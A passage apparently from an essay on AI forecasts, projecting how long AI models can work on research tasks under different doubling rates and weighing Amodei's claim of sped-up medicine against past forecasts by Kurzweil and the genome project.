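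The forecast of an automated researcher depends much more on the borrowed rate. From about three hours in November 2026, the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks would reach about 65 hours by March 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 15 hours if it doubled every seven. None of the five same-rate analogies in the earlier count got the growth rate right. But the same models do both kinds of work here, so there is more reason to expect the rates to match than with chips and batteries. Even with a 65-hour horizon at 50% success, people would still have to choose the problems and check the results unless the models' judgement also improves.

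Amodei's forecast has the worst precedents. Kurzweil's forecast that medicine would improve like computing was wrong about the growth rate, and the forecasts from the genome project came true late and only in part. AI is more likely to help soonest where researchers already have good disease models and quick trials than to speed up progress tenfold everywhere.
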